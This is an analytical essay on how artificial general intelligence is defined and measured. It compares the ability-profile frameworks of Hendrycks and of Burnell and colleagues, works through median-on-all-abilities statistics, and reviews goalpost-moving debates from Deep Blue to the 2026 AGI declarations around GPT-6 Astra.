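| 5 | 4% | 6% |
| 10 | 0% | 0.4% |

GPT-5's unevenness makes surprisingly little difference here. Most of the fall comes from needing several abilities at once, which affects the even system too. The model is crude, and it would overestimate GPT-5 if real jobs used memory storage more than other abilities. Many probably do, because an employee who forgot every conversation overnight would struggle in almost any office. To choose between the rules, researchers would need to know which abilities real work combines, and Burnell and colleagues say that this research still has to be done.

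### Percentiles instead of points

Burnell and colleagues compare AI systems with educated adults on ten faculties, but don't add up the scores. Eight of the faculties are meant as building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and self-restraint. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the eight.

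A system's score on each faculty is the percentage of adults in the sample that it outperforms. The tasks should be private, so that developers can't train on them, and a third party should check them. They should also vary in format and in how hard people find them.

The result is a profile of ten percentiles. A system at the 80th percentile for reasoning and the 20th for attention reasons better than four in five adults but pays attention better than only one in five. Percentiles are easier to interpret than Hendrycks and colleagues' points because they place the system and people on the same scale.

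So far, Burnell and colleagues have published profiles only for hypothetical systems. They say that good tests are scarce for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition, and that many of the good tests for other faculties are public, so models may have trained on them.

They describe three kinds of profile. A system below the human median on one or more faculties has "significant cognitive weaknesses". A system above the median on all ten matches the abilities of at least half the people in the sample. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost all of them.

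A system that scores in the middle of a human sample on each of the ten faculties beats half the sample on any one of them, but this does not mean it beats half the sample on all ten together. Suppose four people are tested on reasoning and attention. One is good at both, one only at reasoning, one only at attention, and one at neither. A system in the middle on both faculties beats two of the four at reasoning and two at attention, but it beats only one person at both.

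### How many people are above average at everything

By definition, half of all people are at or above the median on any one ability. If the ten abilities were independent, like ten coin tosses, the share of people at or above the median on all ten would be (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024.

Abilities aren't independent. Fourati cites a long line of research showing that people who are good at one broad ability tend to be good at the others. Suppose that every pair of abilities has a correlation of 0.5 and that scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The answer is then exactly 1 in 11, and the proof is short:

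1. Give each person eleven independent random numbers from the same bell curve, centered on zero. Call one of them *C*, for what the person's abilities have in common, and the others *S*₁ to *S*₁₀.
2. Let the person's score on the first ability be *C* + *S*₁, on the second *C* + *S*₂, and so on. Any two scores share *C*, which accounts for half the variation in each, so their correlation is 0.5. The median score is zero.
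3. The person is above the median on every ability if *C* + *S* is above zero for all ten, which means that every *S* is greater than −*C*.
4. A bell curve centered on zero is symmetrical, so −*C* behaves just like another draw from it. The ten *S*'s and −*C* are therefore eleven equal draws, and the person passes only if −*C* is the lowest of them.
5. Each of the eleven is equally likely to be the lowest, so the chance is 1 in 11.

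The figure of 0.5 is an assumption that makes the proof neat. Other correlations need a numerical calculation.

| Correlation between each pair of abilities | People above the median on all ten |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,024 |
| 0.3 | about 1 in 27 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 11 |
| 0.7 | about 1 in 6 |
| 1 | 1 in 2 |

Half the population passes only in the last case, where all ten abilities are really one ability. Reaching the median on every ability is therefore a far stricter standard than being as good as an average person. At a correlation of 0.5, ten adults in eleven fall below the median on at least one ability, which Burnell and colleagues would call a significant cognitive weakness in a machine.

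On the same assumptions, a system exactly at the median in all ten abilities would beat one person in 11 at every ability and lose to one in 11 at every ability. It would beat the other nine at some abilities and lose to them at others. Such a system would be unusually even across the abilities, as the standard requires, but not especially clever.

Even a low bar on every ability would exclude many people. If a system had to be above only the tenth percentile on each of the ten abilities, about 60 percent of people would meet the same standard if the correlation between abilities were 0.5, and 35 percent would if the abilities were independent. The bar must be as low as the first percentile to guarantee that at least nine in ten people pass, whatever the correlation. At a correlation of 0.5, about one person in 100,000 would be above the 99th percentile on all ten.

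This doesn't make the profile a bad idea, but it does mean that anyone who sets a rule for machines should report how many people in the sample pass the same rule. Burnell and colleagues' procedure would collect the data needed to calculate that number.

### Scores for later models

Nobody seems to have published an AGI Score for any model newer than GPT-5. In August 2026, the website for Hendrycks and colleagues' framework still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. The 57 percent figure therefore dates from 2025, and it would be a mistake to quote it as the current state of AI.

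GPT-6 Astra's benchmark results are a poor substitute for separate measurements of the ten abilities. Astra's score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath was near-perfect, while the AGI Society lists 59.3 percent on Agents' Last Exam and 57.9 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0. This unevenness may reflect differences between the tests as much as differences in Astra's abilities. Similarly, a runner who finishes a sprint in 11 seconds and a marathon in three hours isn't necessarily better at one than the other, and we would need other people's times to tell. The benchmarks also don't match the ten abilities, and the AGI Society notes that nobody had directly tested Astra on some of the dimensions that researchers have proposed.

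The AGI Society also warns against combining different systems' abilities in one profile. Within days of Astra's release, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra then formalized and checked it. Crediting Astra with both jobs would give it a profile that no single system has, much like a panel score that no individual achieved.

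Some evidence shows how fast the gaps were closing before that. Khoja and Hiscott report that on part of a spatial reasoning test, OpenAI's GPT-4o, from May 2024, scored 43.8 percent, GPT-5 scored 70.8 percent, and people averaged 88.9 percent. On a test of keeping track of one's position in a space, GPT-4o scored 38.8 percent and GPT-5 scored 59.7 percent. But on a test of judging whether the events in a video were physically possible, the best models did only slightly better than guessing.

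Khoja and Hiscott argued that ordinary engineering would close every gap except memory storage, which would need a breakthrough. They thought some weaknesses reflected companies' priorities more than real difficulty, since a small startup had built far better voice models than the leading laboratories. Khoja gave a 50 percent chance that a company would release a model with an AGI Score above 95 percent by the end of 2028, and an 80 percent chance by the end of 2030. In a later note on his article with Hiscott, Khoja wrote that the newest models had made him more confident in this forecast.

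### Whether a human test measures the same thing in a machine

A test is *valid* if it measures what its users think it measures. Repeating a list of digits backward is a reasonable test of working memory in people, because nearly everyone has to do it in roughly the same way. A program that stores the digits in a file and reads them out in reverse would get a perfect score, but the score would be little evidence of how well it can handle a complicated conversation.

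Raven's Progressive Matrices, a well-known IQ test that psychologists use to measure reasoning, partly measured how well AI models could interpret images. Each question is a grid of shapes with one missing, and the test taker has to work out the pattern. Models did worse than most people when they saw the pictures. When they got the same problems described in words, Khoja and Hiscott report, the top models scored 15 to 40 points higher and beat most people. An engineer found something similar with ARC puzzles, where models did much worse if the grid was enlarged without changing the logic, a difference people would hardly notice.

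The descriptions could have made the problems easier, because whoever wrote them had already chosen which features of the picture to mention. That might explain some of the improvement, but probably not all of it on the enlarged grids, where the logic stayed the same.

Test scores can make a model look worse or better than it is. For example, a model that saw a test's questions during training will look better. Hendrycks and colleagues advise evaluators to reword questions and try similar ones, and usually treat a good score on a particular dataset as necessary but not sufficient for credit.

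The theory behind the list also relies on factor analysis, which finds abilities by looking at how people differ, and the same groupings may not hold for machines. Someone who can solve hard calculus problems can almost certainly remember what they did that morning, so a mathematics test for people doesn't need to cover memory. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing memories. Human tests also tend to leave out anything that everybody can do, since a question that everyone answers correctly doesn't help to tell people apart. They may therefore miss the abilities that a machine lacks.

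Hendrycks and colleagues partly deal with this by testing simple things directly, such as whether a system knows what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete. They also cite two 2024 studies which found that many AI abilities improve together as developers use more computing power in training. That suggests machine abilities are related, but not that they form the same ten groups as human ones.

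A good score on a human test is weaker evidence of ability in a machine than in a person, and a machine may score badly for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. The best remedy is to test each ability in several formats. If a model reasons well in words and badly in pictures, its profile should record strong reasoning and weak vision. Burnell and colleagues also call for varied formats, because an odd feature of one task can raise or lower scores for both people and machines.

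### Notebooks and search engines

Hendrycks and colleagues call the ways a system may work around its weaknesses "capability contortions" and think they create an illusion of generality. One example is putting an entire project's files into a model's working memory because it can't learn them permanently. They argue that this is expensive, can overload the model's attention and fails on tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience. Another example is giving the model a search engine to make up for its unreliable recall. A search engine can find public facts, but it can't replace a memory of what a particular customer said last month.

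People use workarounds all the time. They keep diaries, wear glasses and look up phone numbers instead of memorizing them. A lawyer with a bad memory and excellent notes can be a very good lawyer, so it would be odd to penalize a machine for relying on notes.

Burnell and colleagues would let a system keep its built-in tools when it is tested. They note that the human brain also has specialized parts, and they are interested in what a system can do, not how it does it. But they acknowledge that a system looking up a historical date on the internet shows only that it can search.

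The two groups are partly answering different questions. A test of why a system fails should remove its tools and measure each ability alone, as a doctor tests each eye separately, while a test of whether it can do what people do should allow tools and be long and varied enough that a poor workaround would fail. If a system with a notebook remembers a preference from three weeks ago and applies it without a reminder, about as dependably as a good assistant, it has passed the memory test that matters in practice. Hendrycks and colleagues' own storage tasks are mostly of this kind, so a system with a good enough notebook could earn points on them.

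### Whether human abilities are the right list

The two lists of ten overlap but don't match. Hendrycks and colleagues make speed worth ten points, and without it GPT-5's score would be 60 percent instead of 57. Burnell and colleagues leave speed off their list because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, though they would still measure it separately. Only Burnell and colleagues list attention and metacognition as faculties of their own.

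GPT-5's total score depends on how the abilities are weighted. If knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics together counted for half the total, GPT-5 would score 68 percent. Hendrycks and colleagues say they chose equal weights to favor breadth and that other weights could be reasonable. They leave out physical skills, and their examples are in English.

Any list of abilities that includes the senses lowers the scores of people who lack one, however intelligent they are. Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind from early childhood, graduated from Radcliffe College and wrote a dozen books. She would have scored nothing for visual processing and little for auditory processing, so her AGI Score could hardly have been much above 80 percent, and the geometric mean of her scores would have been zero. Burnell and colleagues say in a footnote that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently.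 But they also expect a significant weakness in any one faculty to stop a system from doing some things that most people can do. Both statements are true of Keller, but only the second is about generality as they define it.

Machines also have abilities that people lack. Burnell and colleagues mention perception by lidar, which measures distances with laser light, and they expect AI systems to develop abilities that don't fit their list. A score based on a list of human abilities doesn't count these.

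That choice is reasonable for judging whether a machine matches people, but it is a poor guide to how useful or dangerous the machine is. Hendrycks and colleagues say that their score doesn't directly predict automation. They also name several kinds of AI that could arrive before AGI, including one that can design and produce a virus capable of causing a pandemic. Such a system might still lose many points for having no sense of rhythm and no memory of the previous day.

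## How the definition of machine intelligence changes as systems improve

People had been proposing tests of machine intelligence for 75 years when Hendrycks and colleagues published their list of abilities in 2025. When a machine passed one of these tests, many people decided that it hadn't been a good test. Supporters of AI call this moving the goalposts. Some critics make the opposite complaint, that companies have lowered the standard so that they can claim to have met it.

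### Whatever machines haven't done yet

The *AI effect* is the tendency to stop calling a task a sign of intelligence once machines can do it. Pamela McCorduck wrote in *Machines Who Think*, her history of AI, that whenever someone got a computer to play good checkers or solve a simple but informal problem, critics said this wasn't thinking. She found it an "odd paradox" that other fields absorbed AI's successes and left AI researchers with only the unsolved problems. The roboticist Rodney Brooks complained in 2002 that once people understand how a system works, they call it just computation.

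The best-known statement of the idea that the definition of machine intelligence changes as systems improve comes from the computer scientist Larry Tesler. Douglas Hofstadter quoted it in 1979 as "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet", but Tesler later said that his remark was about intelligence, not AI.

The version about AI is mostly about labels. Reading printed text was once an AI research problem, and now people call it scanning, a harmless change. The version about intelligence would make AGI impossible by definition, because if a machine could do everything, nothing would count as intelligence. It would also mean that people no longer showed intelligence by multiplying once calculators arrived.

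Tesler was joking, but people may reason a little like this. The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin reported in 2023 that reading about advances in AI led people to rate traits machines seem to lack as more essential to being human. The ratings were about being human rather than being intelligent, but the same tendency could affect how people define intelligence.

### Four ways to move a goalpost

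Suppose a school wants to know which children can swim, and its test is to cross the pool once. It could change the test in at least four ways:

- *Finding a poor proxy*: a child crosses by walking along the bottom, so the school moves the test to the deep end.
- *Revising the concept*: the school decides that a real swimmer must also be able to rescue someone.
- *Raising the threshold*: the school requires ten lengths instead of one.
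- *Lowering the threshold*: the school accepts half a length.

Moving to the deep end is fair, even to the child who loses a certificate, because the school still wants to know the same thing. The other changes may be sensible too, but any of them would prevent the school from comparing this year's swimmers with last year's.

Skeptics as a group can seem to change their standard for machine intelligence even when none of them has. Suppose one skeptic says in 1980 that no machine will ever play great chess, another that no machine will hold a conversation, and a third that no machine will make a scientific discovery. When a machine wins at chess, the first skeptic concedes and the other two go on objecting. The group seems to have moved its objection from chess to conversation, though neither remaining skeptic changed their mind. Proving that someone changed their standard requires two dated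 statements by the same person or organization.

### Chess before and after Deep Blue

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1950 that people generally thought good chess required thinking. He predicted that a machine that played well would therefore force them either to admit that machines could think or to narrow their idea of thinking. In 1958, Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor".

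In 1979, Hofstadter predicted that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, and that it might say it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry.

IBM's Deep Blue, which could examine about 200 million positions a second, took a game from Garry Kasparov in 1996 and won a match against him in 1997. It could only play chess. "I used to think chess required thought," Douglas Hofstadter told the *New York Times* in 1996. "Now, I realize it doesn't." He compared playing chess without thought to flying without flapping one's wings. In 1997, the AI researcher Drew McDermott used the same comparison to reach the opposite conclusion. He argued that denying that Deep Blue thinks about chess is like denying that an airplane flies because its wings don't flap.

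Hofstadter had predicted that only a general intelligence would beat everyone at chess. Deep Blue did it without being able to do anything except play chess, so the prediction was false. Chess was a poor proxy for general intelligence, but this became undeniable only when a machine without general intelligence passed the test. Hofstadter's remark that chess requires no thought at all goes further, because it narrows the concept of thinking, as Shannon expected. McDermott could be right that Deep Blue thought about chess, even though chess is a bad test of general intelligence.

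### The Turing test

Turing predicted in 1950 that, in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questioning.

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran the experiment in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) with 284 students and paid online workers. Each judge held two typed conversations at once, one with a person and one with a machine, and after five minutes had to say which was the person. In some conditions, the researchers told the model to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang.

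| System | How often judges took it for the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 playing the character | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 playing the character | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without the character | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without the character | 36% |
| ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o without the character | 21% |

Judges facing GPT-4.5 in character were right only 27 percent of the time, so Turing's forecast came true about 25 years late.

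Critics such as Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that programs can pass the Turing test by exploiting superficial conversational cues and the gullibility of non-expert judges. They cite Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy in 2014. Goostman isn't a very good comparison for GPT-4.5, because it fooled only a third of its judges, while judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human over a real person nearly three times out of four.

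Jones and Bergen's figures are stronger evidence against the test. ELIZA mostly turns the user's statements into questions, yet it did slightly better than GPT-4o, a far more capable system. GPT-4.5's score doubled when only its instructions changed. Playing a character well takes some ability, but a test that scores ELIZA and GPT-4o about the same is measuring something other than intelligence. Jones and Bergen describe it as a test of how humanlike a system seems.

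Many of the critics had rejected the Turing test long before any machine passed it. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block published their objections in 1980 and 1981. In 2014, after claims that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had passed, Gary Marcus proposed testing whether a program could watch any television show or online video and answer questions about it. He still held to this standard a decade later, when a similar task came first on the list in his bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher (Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*).

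In 2011, the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed replacing the Turing test with questions about what a pronoun refers to in sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big." He hoped that such questions would need common sense and could not be answered with simple tricks. By 2019, language models were getting more than 90 percent right, and many researchers concluded that the questions had needed less common sense than they thought. They may well have been right, but supporters of AI complain that researchers discount tests in this way once machines pass them. People had recommended this test precisely because it was supposed to avoid the Turing test's weaknesses.

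### A series of tests with no final exam

ARC Prize has replaced its test twice. When OpenAI's o3 did well on the first version in December 2024, François Chollet wrote that passing it was not the same as achieving AGI. He said AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. ARC Prize warned at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a saturated benchmark would not be "proof of achieving AGI", and repeated the warning when Astra saturated it.

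The stated purpose of the ARC-AGI series is to measure the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI, so the tests have to change as systems improve. Failing one shows that a system lacks something people have, but passing shows only that the gap isn't in what was tested. ARC Prize had never said that passing ARC-AGI-3 would amount to AGI, so it didn't change its standard for AGI in September 2026. However, the "AGI" in the name makes it understandable if people thought otherwise.

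Before the launch, ARC Prize's researchers expected AI systems to need many more actions than people, even in games the systems finished. But Astra needed fewer, and ARC Prize reported this openly.

The next version of ARC Prize's benchmark may be harder to defend. ARC Prize is considering how to test "recursive self-improvement and open-ended innovation". Until now it has kept only tasks that at least two members of the public could solve. Most adults have never invented anything, so to test innovation ARC Prize could easily drop that requirement and set the threshold above what ordinary people can do.

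### September 2026

The idea of an "AGI era" was circulating at OpenAI before Astra's results came out. On August 4, OpenAI's chief futurist Joshua Achiam and Jaffee discussed in *OpenAI's Joshua Achiam* (2026) whether society had already entered one without fully noticing.

Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, called AGI "a very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term" in a podcast interview that Sources' *Trailer* announced for September 1, Information Age reports. He also said that AGI was "sort of" here, or close, and that declaring its arrival would have no significance.

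Two days later, Greg Brockman came close to declaring that AGI had arrived. He told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", and closed the briefing by welcoming them to it. Fried describes this as Brockman's personal belief. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying "I think we're there" while leaving readers to decide for themselves. In the account that Siegler quotes, a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, and Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". OpenAI's official launch posts listed benchmark results and didn't mention AGI.

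On Sunday, September 6, Jensen Huang said that AGI had arrived, without his earlier qualifications. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) explains that he was replying in agreement to Chase Lochmiller, who had called the city of Abilene "the birthplace of AGI". Lochmiller's company built the Texas data center OpenAI uses, and Huang sold the chips. On the same day, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay calling for extreme caution and predicting voluntary slowdowns.

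Marcus answered Huang within hours. According to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, he complained of "no evidence and no definitions" and of an attempt to take over a scientific question "by corporate fiat". His first reaction to Astra itself, which members of a physics forum reproduced in gleem's thread *On Progress Toward AGI*, had been friendlier. He thought the model looked like a genuine advance, but that success on ARC-AGI, "despite the name", was not proof of AGI, and that the key question was how robust the model's abilities were.

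The consultancy Forrester agreed with Huang's verdict but not his method, because it could apply criteria it had published in August 2025.

| | Verdict on AGI | Definition used | What they stood to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brockman | "We're there" | None; readers decide | OpenAI is preparing to sell shares to the public |
| Altman | "Sort of" here | Calls the term poorly defined | The same |
| Huang | Arrived | None | Nvidia sells the chips and put $30 billion into OpenAI |
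| Marcus | Not shown | Ten tasks from the 2024 bet | His reputation as a skeptic, and a bet for charity |
| ARC Prize | Not claimed | Learning any human skill as efficiently as people | It makes tests of what AI can't yet do |
| Forrester | Arrived, "barely competent" | Its own criteria from 2025 | It sells advice on AI |

Nearly everyone in the table had some reason to favor the verdict they gave. That doesn't make any of them wrong, but it is a reason to check their arguments carefully. Brockman's and Huang's statements are hard to check because they contain almost no argument.

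Any financial motive for the declaration didn't pay off immediately for Nvidia, whose shares fell 2 percent on the next trading day, while shares of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, rose 15 percent (Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*). The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI". He had spent three hours supervising GPT-5.6 as it moved his old playlists to a new service. Because Astra is a different model, his experience is little evidence about it.

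Brockman didn't choose a definition, so reporters used different ones. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, reported the claim beside the charter's phrase about outperforming people at most economically valuable work. Constantin used "generally smarter than humans", from OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI*.

Astra would have had trouble meeting the charter's definition, since none of its work in Epoch AI's October test was good enough for a manager to accept without changes. One research group's tasks can't establish how Astra would perform across the economy, but they are more evidence than OpenAI offered. The claim that a system is "generally smarter than humans" is easier to make, mainly because it is so hard to test.

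### When the definition was worth money

For several years the definition of AGI had legal consequences. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the clause from 2019, when OpenAI agreed to license its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Under that agreement, Microsoft's commercial rights would end once AGI arrived. The definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter was too vague to settle a dispute over such valuable rights.

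The Information reported in December 2024 that a 2023 agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI defined AGI by profit. Under the agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion in total.

Defining general intelligence by profit changed the concept completely, because the test doesn't measure accuracy or breadth. Profit depends on prices, competition and advertising, so a system that cured every disease would fail the test if OpenAI gave it away. Alphabet, which makes most of its money from advertising, earned about $100 billion in 2024, but that was not evidence that its search engine was generally intelligent.

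The terms changed again in October 2025, when OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft would keep its rights to confidential research methods until then or through 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI therefore had a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft had a reason to dispute it, which is presumably why they wanted a panel.

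In April 2026, the companies removed the link. The payments now run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", according to OpenAI (2026), and Microsoft's license lasts through 2032. Brockman's announcement four months later therefore cost Microsoft nothing. The new terms removed one motive for making the claim, but they also meant that no outsiders had to check it anymore.

### Did the enthusiasts weaken the concept?

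Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that the term AGI kept roughly the same meaning for many years, until enthusiasts redefined it as success on benchmarks or as economically useful work, "often in parallel with growing commercial and strategic incentives". The definitions OpenAI and Nvidia have used over time support this claim better than those researchers have used.

In January 2025, Altman wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI. Goldman (2025) reported in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift* that by August he was saying the term wasn't useful. According to Windows Central, he later said on a podcast that "we never defined that" and proposed agreeing that AGI "kinda went whooshing by". But OpenAI's charter had defined AGI since 2018. Perhaps he meant that the field had never agreed on a definition. Even so, it is odd to announce that AGI has gone by without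 checking that claim against OpenAI's own published definition.

Huang's standard has changed each time. In 2024 he expected AGI within five years if it meant a set of tests on which software did perhaps 8 percent better than most people. In March 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him about an AI that could start, grow and run a successful technology company. "I think it's now," Huang answered, then qualified this by noting that the question was about a $1 billion company (Keegan, in *Jensen Huang*). In September he gave no standard. A test score and a successful company can't be placed on one scale, and the September statement offers nothing to compare with either, so he hasn't exactly lowered the threshold.

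The charge of lowering the bar is weaker against researchers. Marcus made it against Shane Legg in 2023, accusing him of settling for typical human performance, but Legg's formal measure from 2007 set no threshold, human or otherwise. The 2007 definition from Goertzel and Pennachin required only a "reasonable degree" of self-understanding and self-control. Chen and colleagues set a higher threshold, requiring an AGI to do nearly every cognitive task that people can. They did change the concept, from learning to solve new problems to what a system can already do. That change weakens the definition only if learning is the harder part, which it was for the models of 2025, though Astra's results on unfamiliar games make this less obvious now.

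### Did the skeptics retreat?

Chen and colleagues accuse skeptics of changing their criteria for intelligence each time AI systems succeed. Marcus is the fairest skeptic to check this accusation against, because he has written down his criteria more often than almost anyone.

In 2022, Gary Marcus listed five tasks for AI, such as following the plot of a movie and working as a cook in an unfamiliar kitchen. He offered Elon Musk a bet on them, and with Vivek Wadhwa he raised the stake to $500,000 (Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*). Musk would have won if AI managed any three of the five by 2029, which is as many as an ordinary person can do.

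The 2024 bet between Marcus and Brundage lists ten tasks, of which AI must complete eight by the end of 2027. They say that four of the tasks suit ordinary adults, two need an expert, and four "push to the limits of the most proficient humans". The last group includes writing Pulitzer-caliber books and Oscar-caliber screenplays. Someone who could do all the ordinary and expert tasks would complete only six, and would need two of the hardest to reach eight. Probably no one alive could do that.

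The threshold rose between 2022 and 2024, but not because a machine had passed the earlier test. Marcus and Brundage say they combined two of Marcus's older lists, one of criteria for AGI and one for matching leading humans. They dropped the physical tasks because progress in robot hardware was hard to predict. They did not explain why they used feats of the most talented people as evidence of the "G" in AGI.

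Some of the tasks also allow no mistakes. The coding task requires more than 10,000 lines of code without a bug, which human programmers rarely manage. A later clarification of the mathematics task requires a system to convert all 20 of 20 proofs into a form that a computer can check. A system that gets 95 percent of such proofs right would have a 36 percent chance of passing.

The terms are generous in other ways. Judges can allow about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work to adapt a system to each task, far more help than ARC Prize allows. Marcus and Brundage also agreed only that eight successes would be strong evidence for AGI, so a system with fewer could still be AGI.

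In September, Roytburg mistakenly presented the list of tasks in Marcus's bet, which includes writing an Oscar-caliber screenplay, as a description of what a well-educated adult can do. Forrester wrote that Marcus had helped to develop a definition and "then shifted the debate" to the harder tasks in the bet. But the bet came first, in December 2024, and the definition, by Hendrycks, Marcus and colleagues, followed in October 2025. The definition uses a well-educated adult as its standard, so Marcus's stated threshold went down.

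That definition would have given Marcus a better reply to Huang. He had already signed it, and nobody had published a score for Astra on it, so he could have said that the claim was untested by that standard. Instead he pointed to the bet and wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had managed any of the ten tasks. Within days OpenAI announced the Navier–Stokes proof, which Astra had formalized. The proof made Marcus's statement look less secure, although the judges might not accept it, since it is one proof rather than 20 and they would have to decide how much people contributed.

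### Telling a fair revision from an unfair one

Three questions help separate an honest correction to the definition from an excuse. Did someone write down the new criterion before a machine met it? Can ordinary people still meet it? Can critics of the old test state why it failed?

| Change | Written down beforehand | Ordinary people meet it | Stated fault in the old test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess stops counting as a sign of general intelligence | No | Yes | Yes: a machine that could only play chess passed |
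| Marcus replaces the Turing test with questions about videos, 2014 | Yes | Yes | Yes: tricks fool judges |
| ARC Prize replaces its puzzles with games, 2026 | Yes | Partly | Yes: puzzles don't test exploring or setting goals |
| Marcus's five tasks become ten, 2024 | Yes | No | None for adding the hardest tasks |
| OpenAI and Microsoft adopt a profit test, 2023 | Yes, in private | No | None in public |
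| Brockman announces the "AGI era", 2026 | No | Nobody can tell | None |

ARC Prize gets only a "partly" because most human attempts at the public games failed.

A revised definition can be justified without good answers to all three questions. Hofstadter changed his mind about chess only after seeing a machine play it well, but he was still right to stop treating chess skill as a sign of general intelligence. Writing a criterion in advance is mainly evidence of good faith, and it matters most when the other two answers are in dispute. The question about ordinary people tests whether the criterion is correct, so a "no" there is more serious, even if the criterion was written in advance.

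These questions are better at detecting thresholds that skeptics set too high than thresholds that enthusiasts set too low, because ordinary people easily pass a low threshold. To detect a threshold that is too low, one must also ask whether something that plainly isn't generally intelligent would pass. The profit test is too low by this standard, because Alphabet earns enough to meet it.

Forrester's criteria, published 13 months before Astra, have the same problem. People can meet them. Forrester defines AGI as software that pursues goals "across domains", but its first stage requires a system to be effective only "within a specific domain under close supervision". A good contract-review program might manage that, and so might a trainee in their first week at a law firm. Passing this stage doesn't show that either is generally intelligent, although the trainee is.
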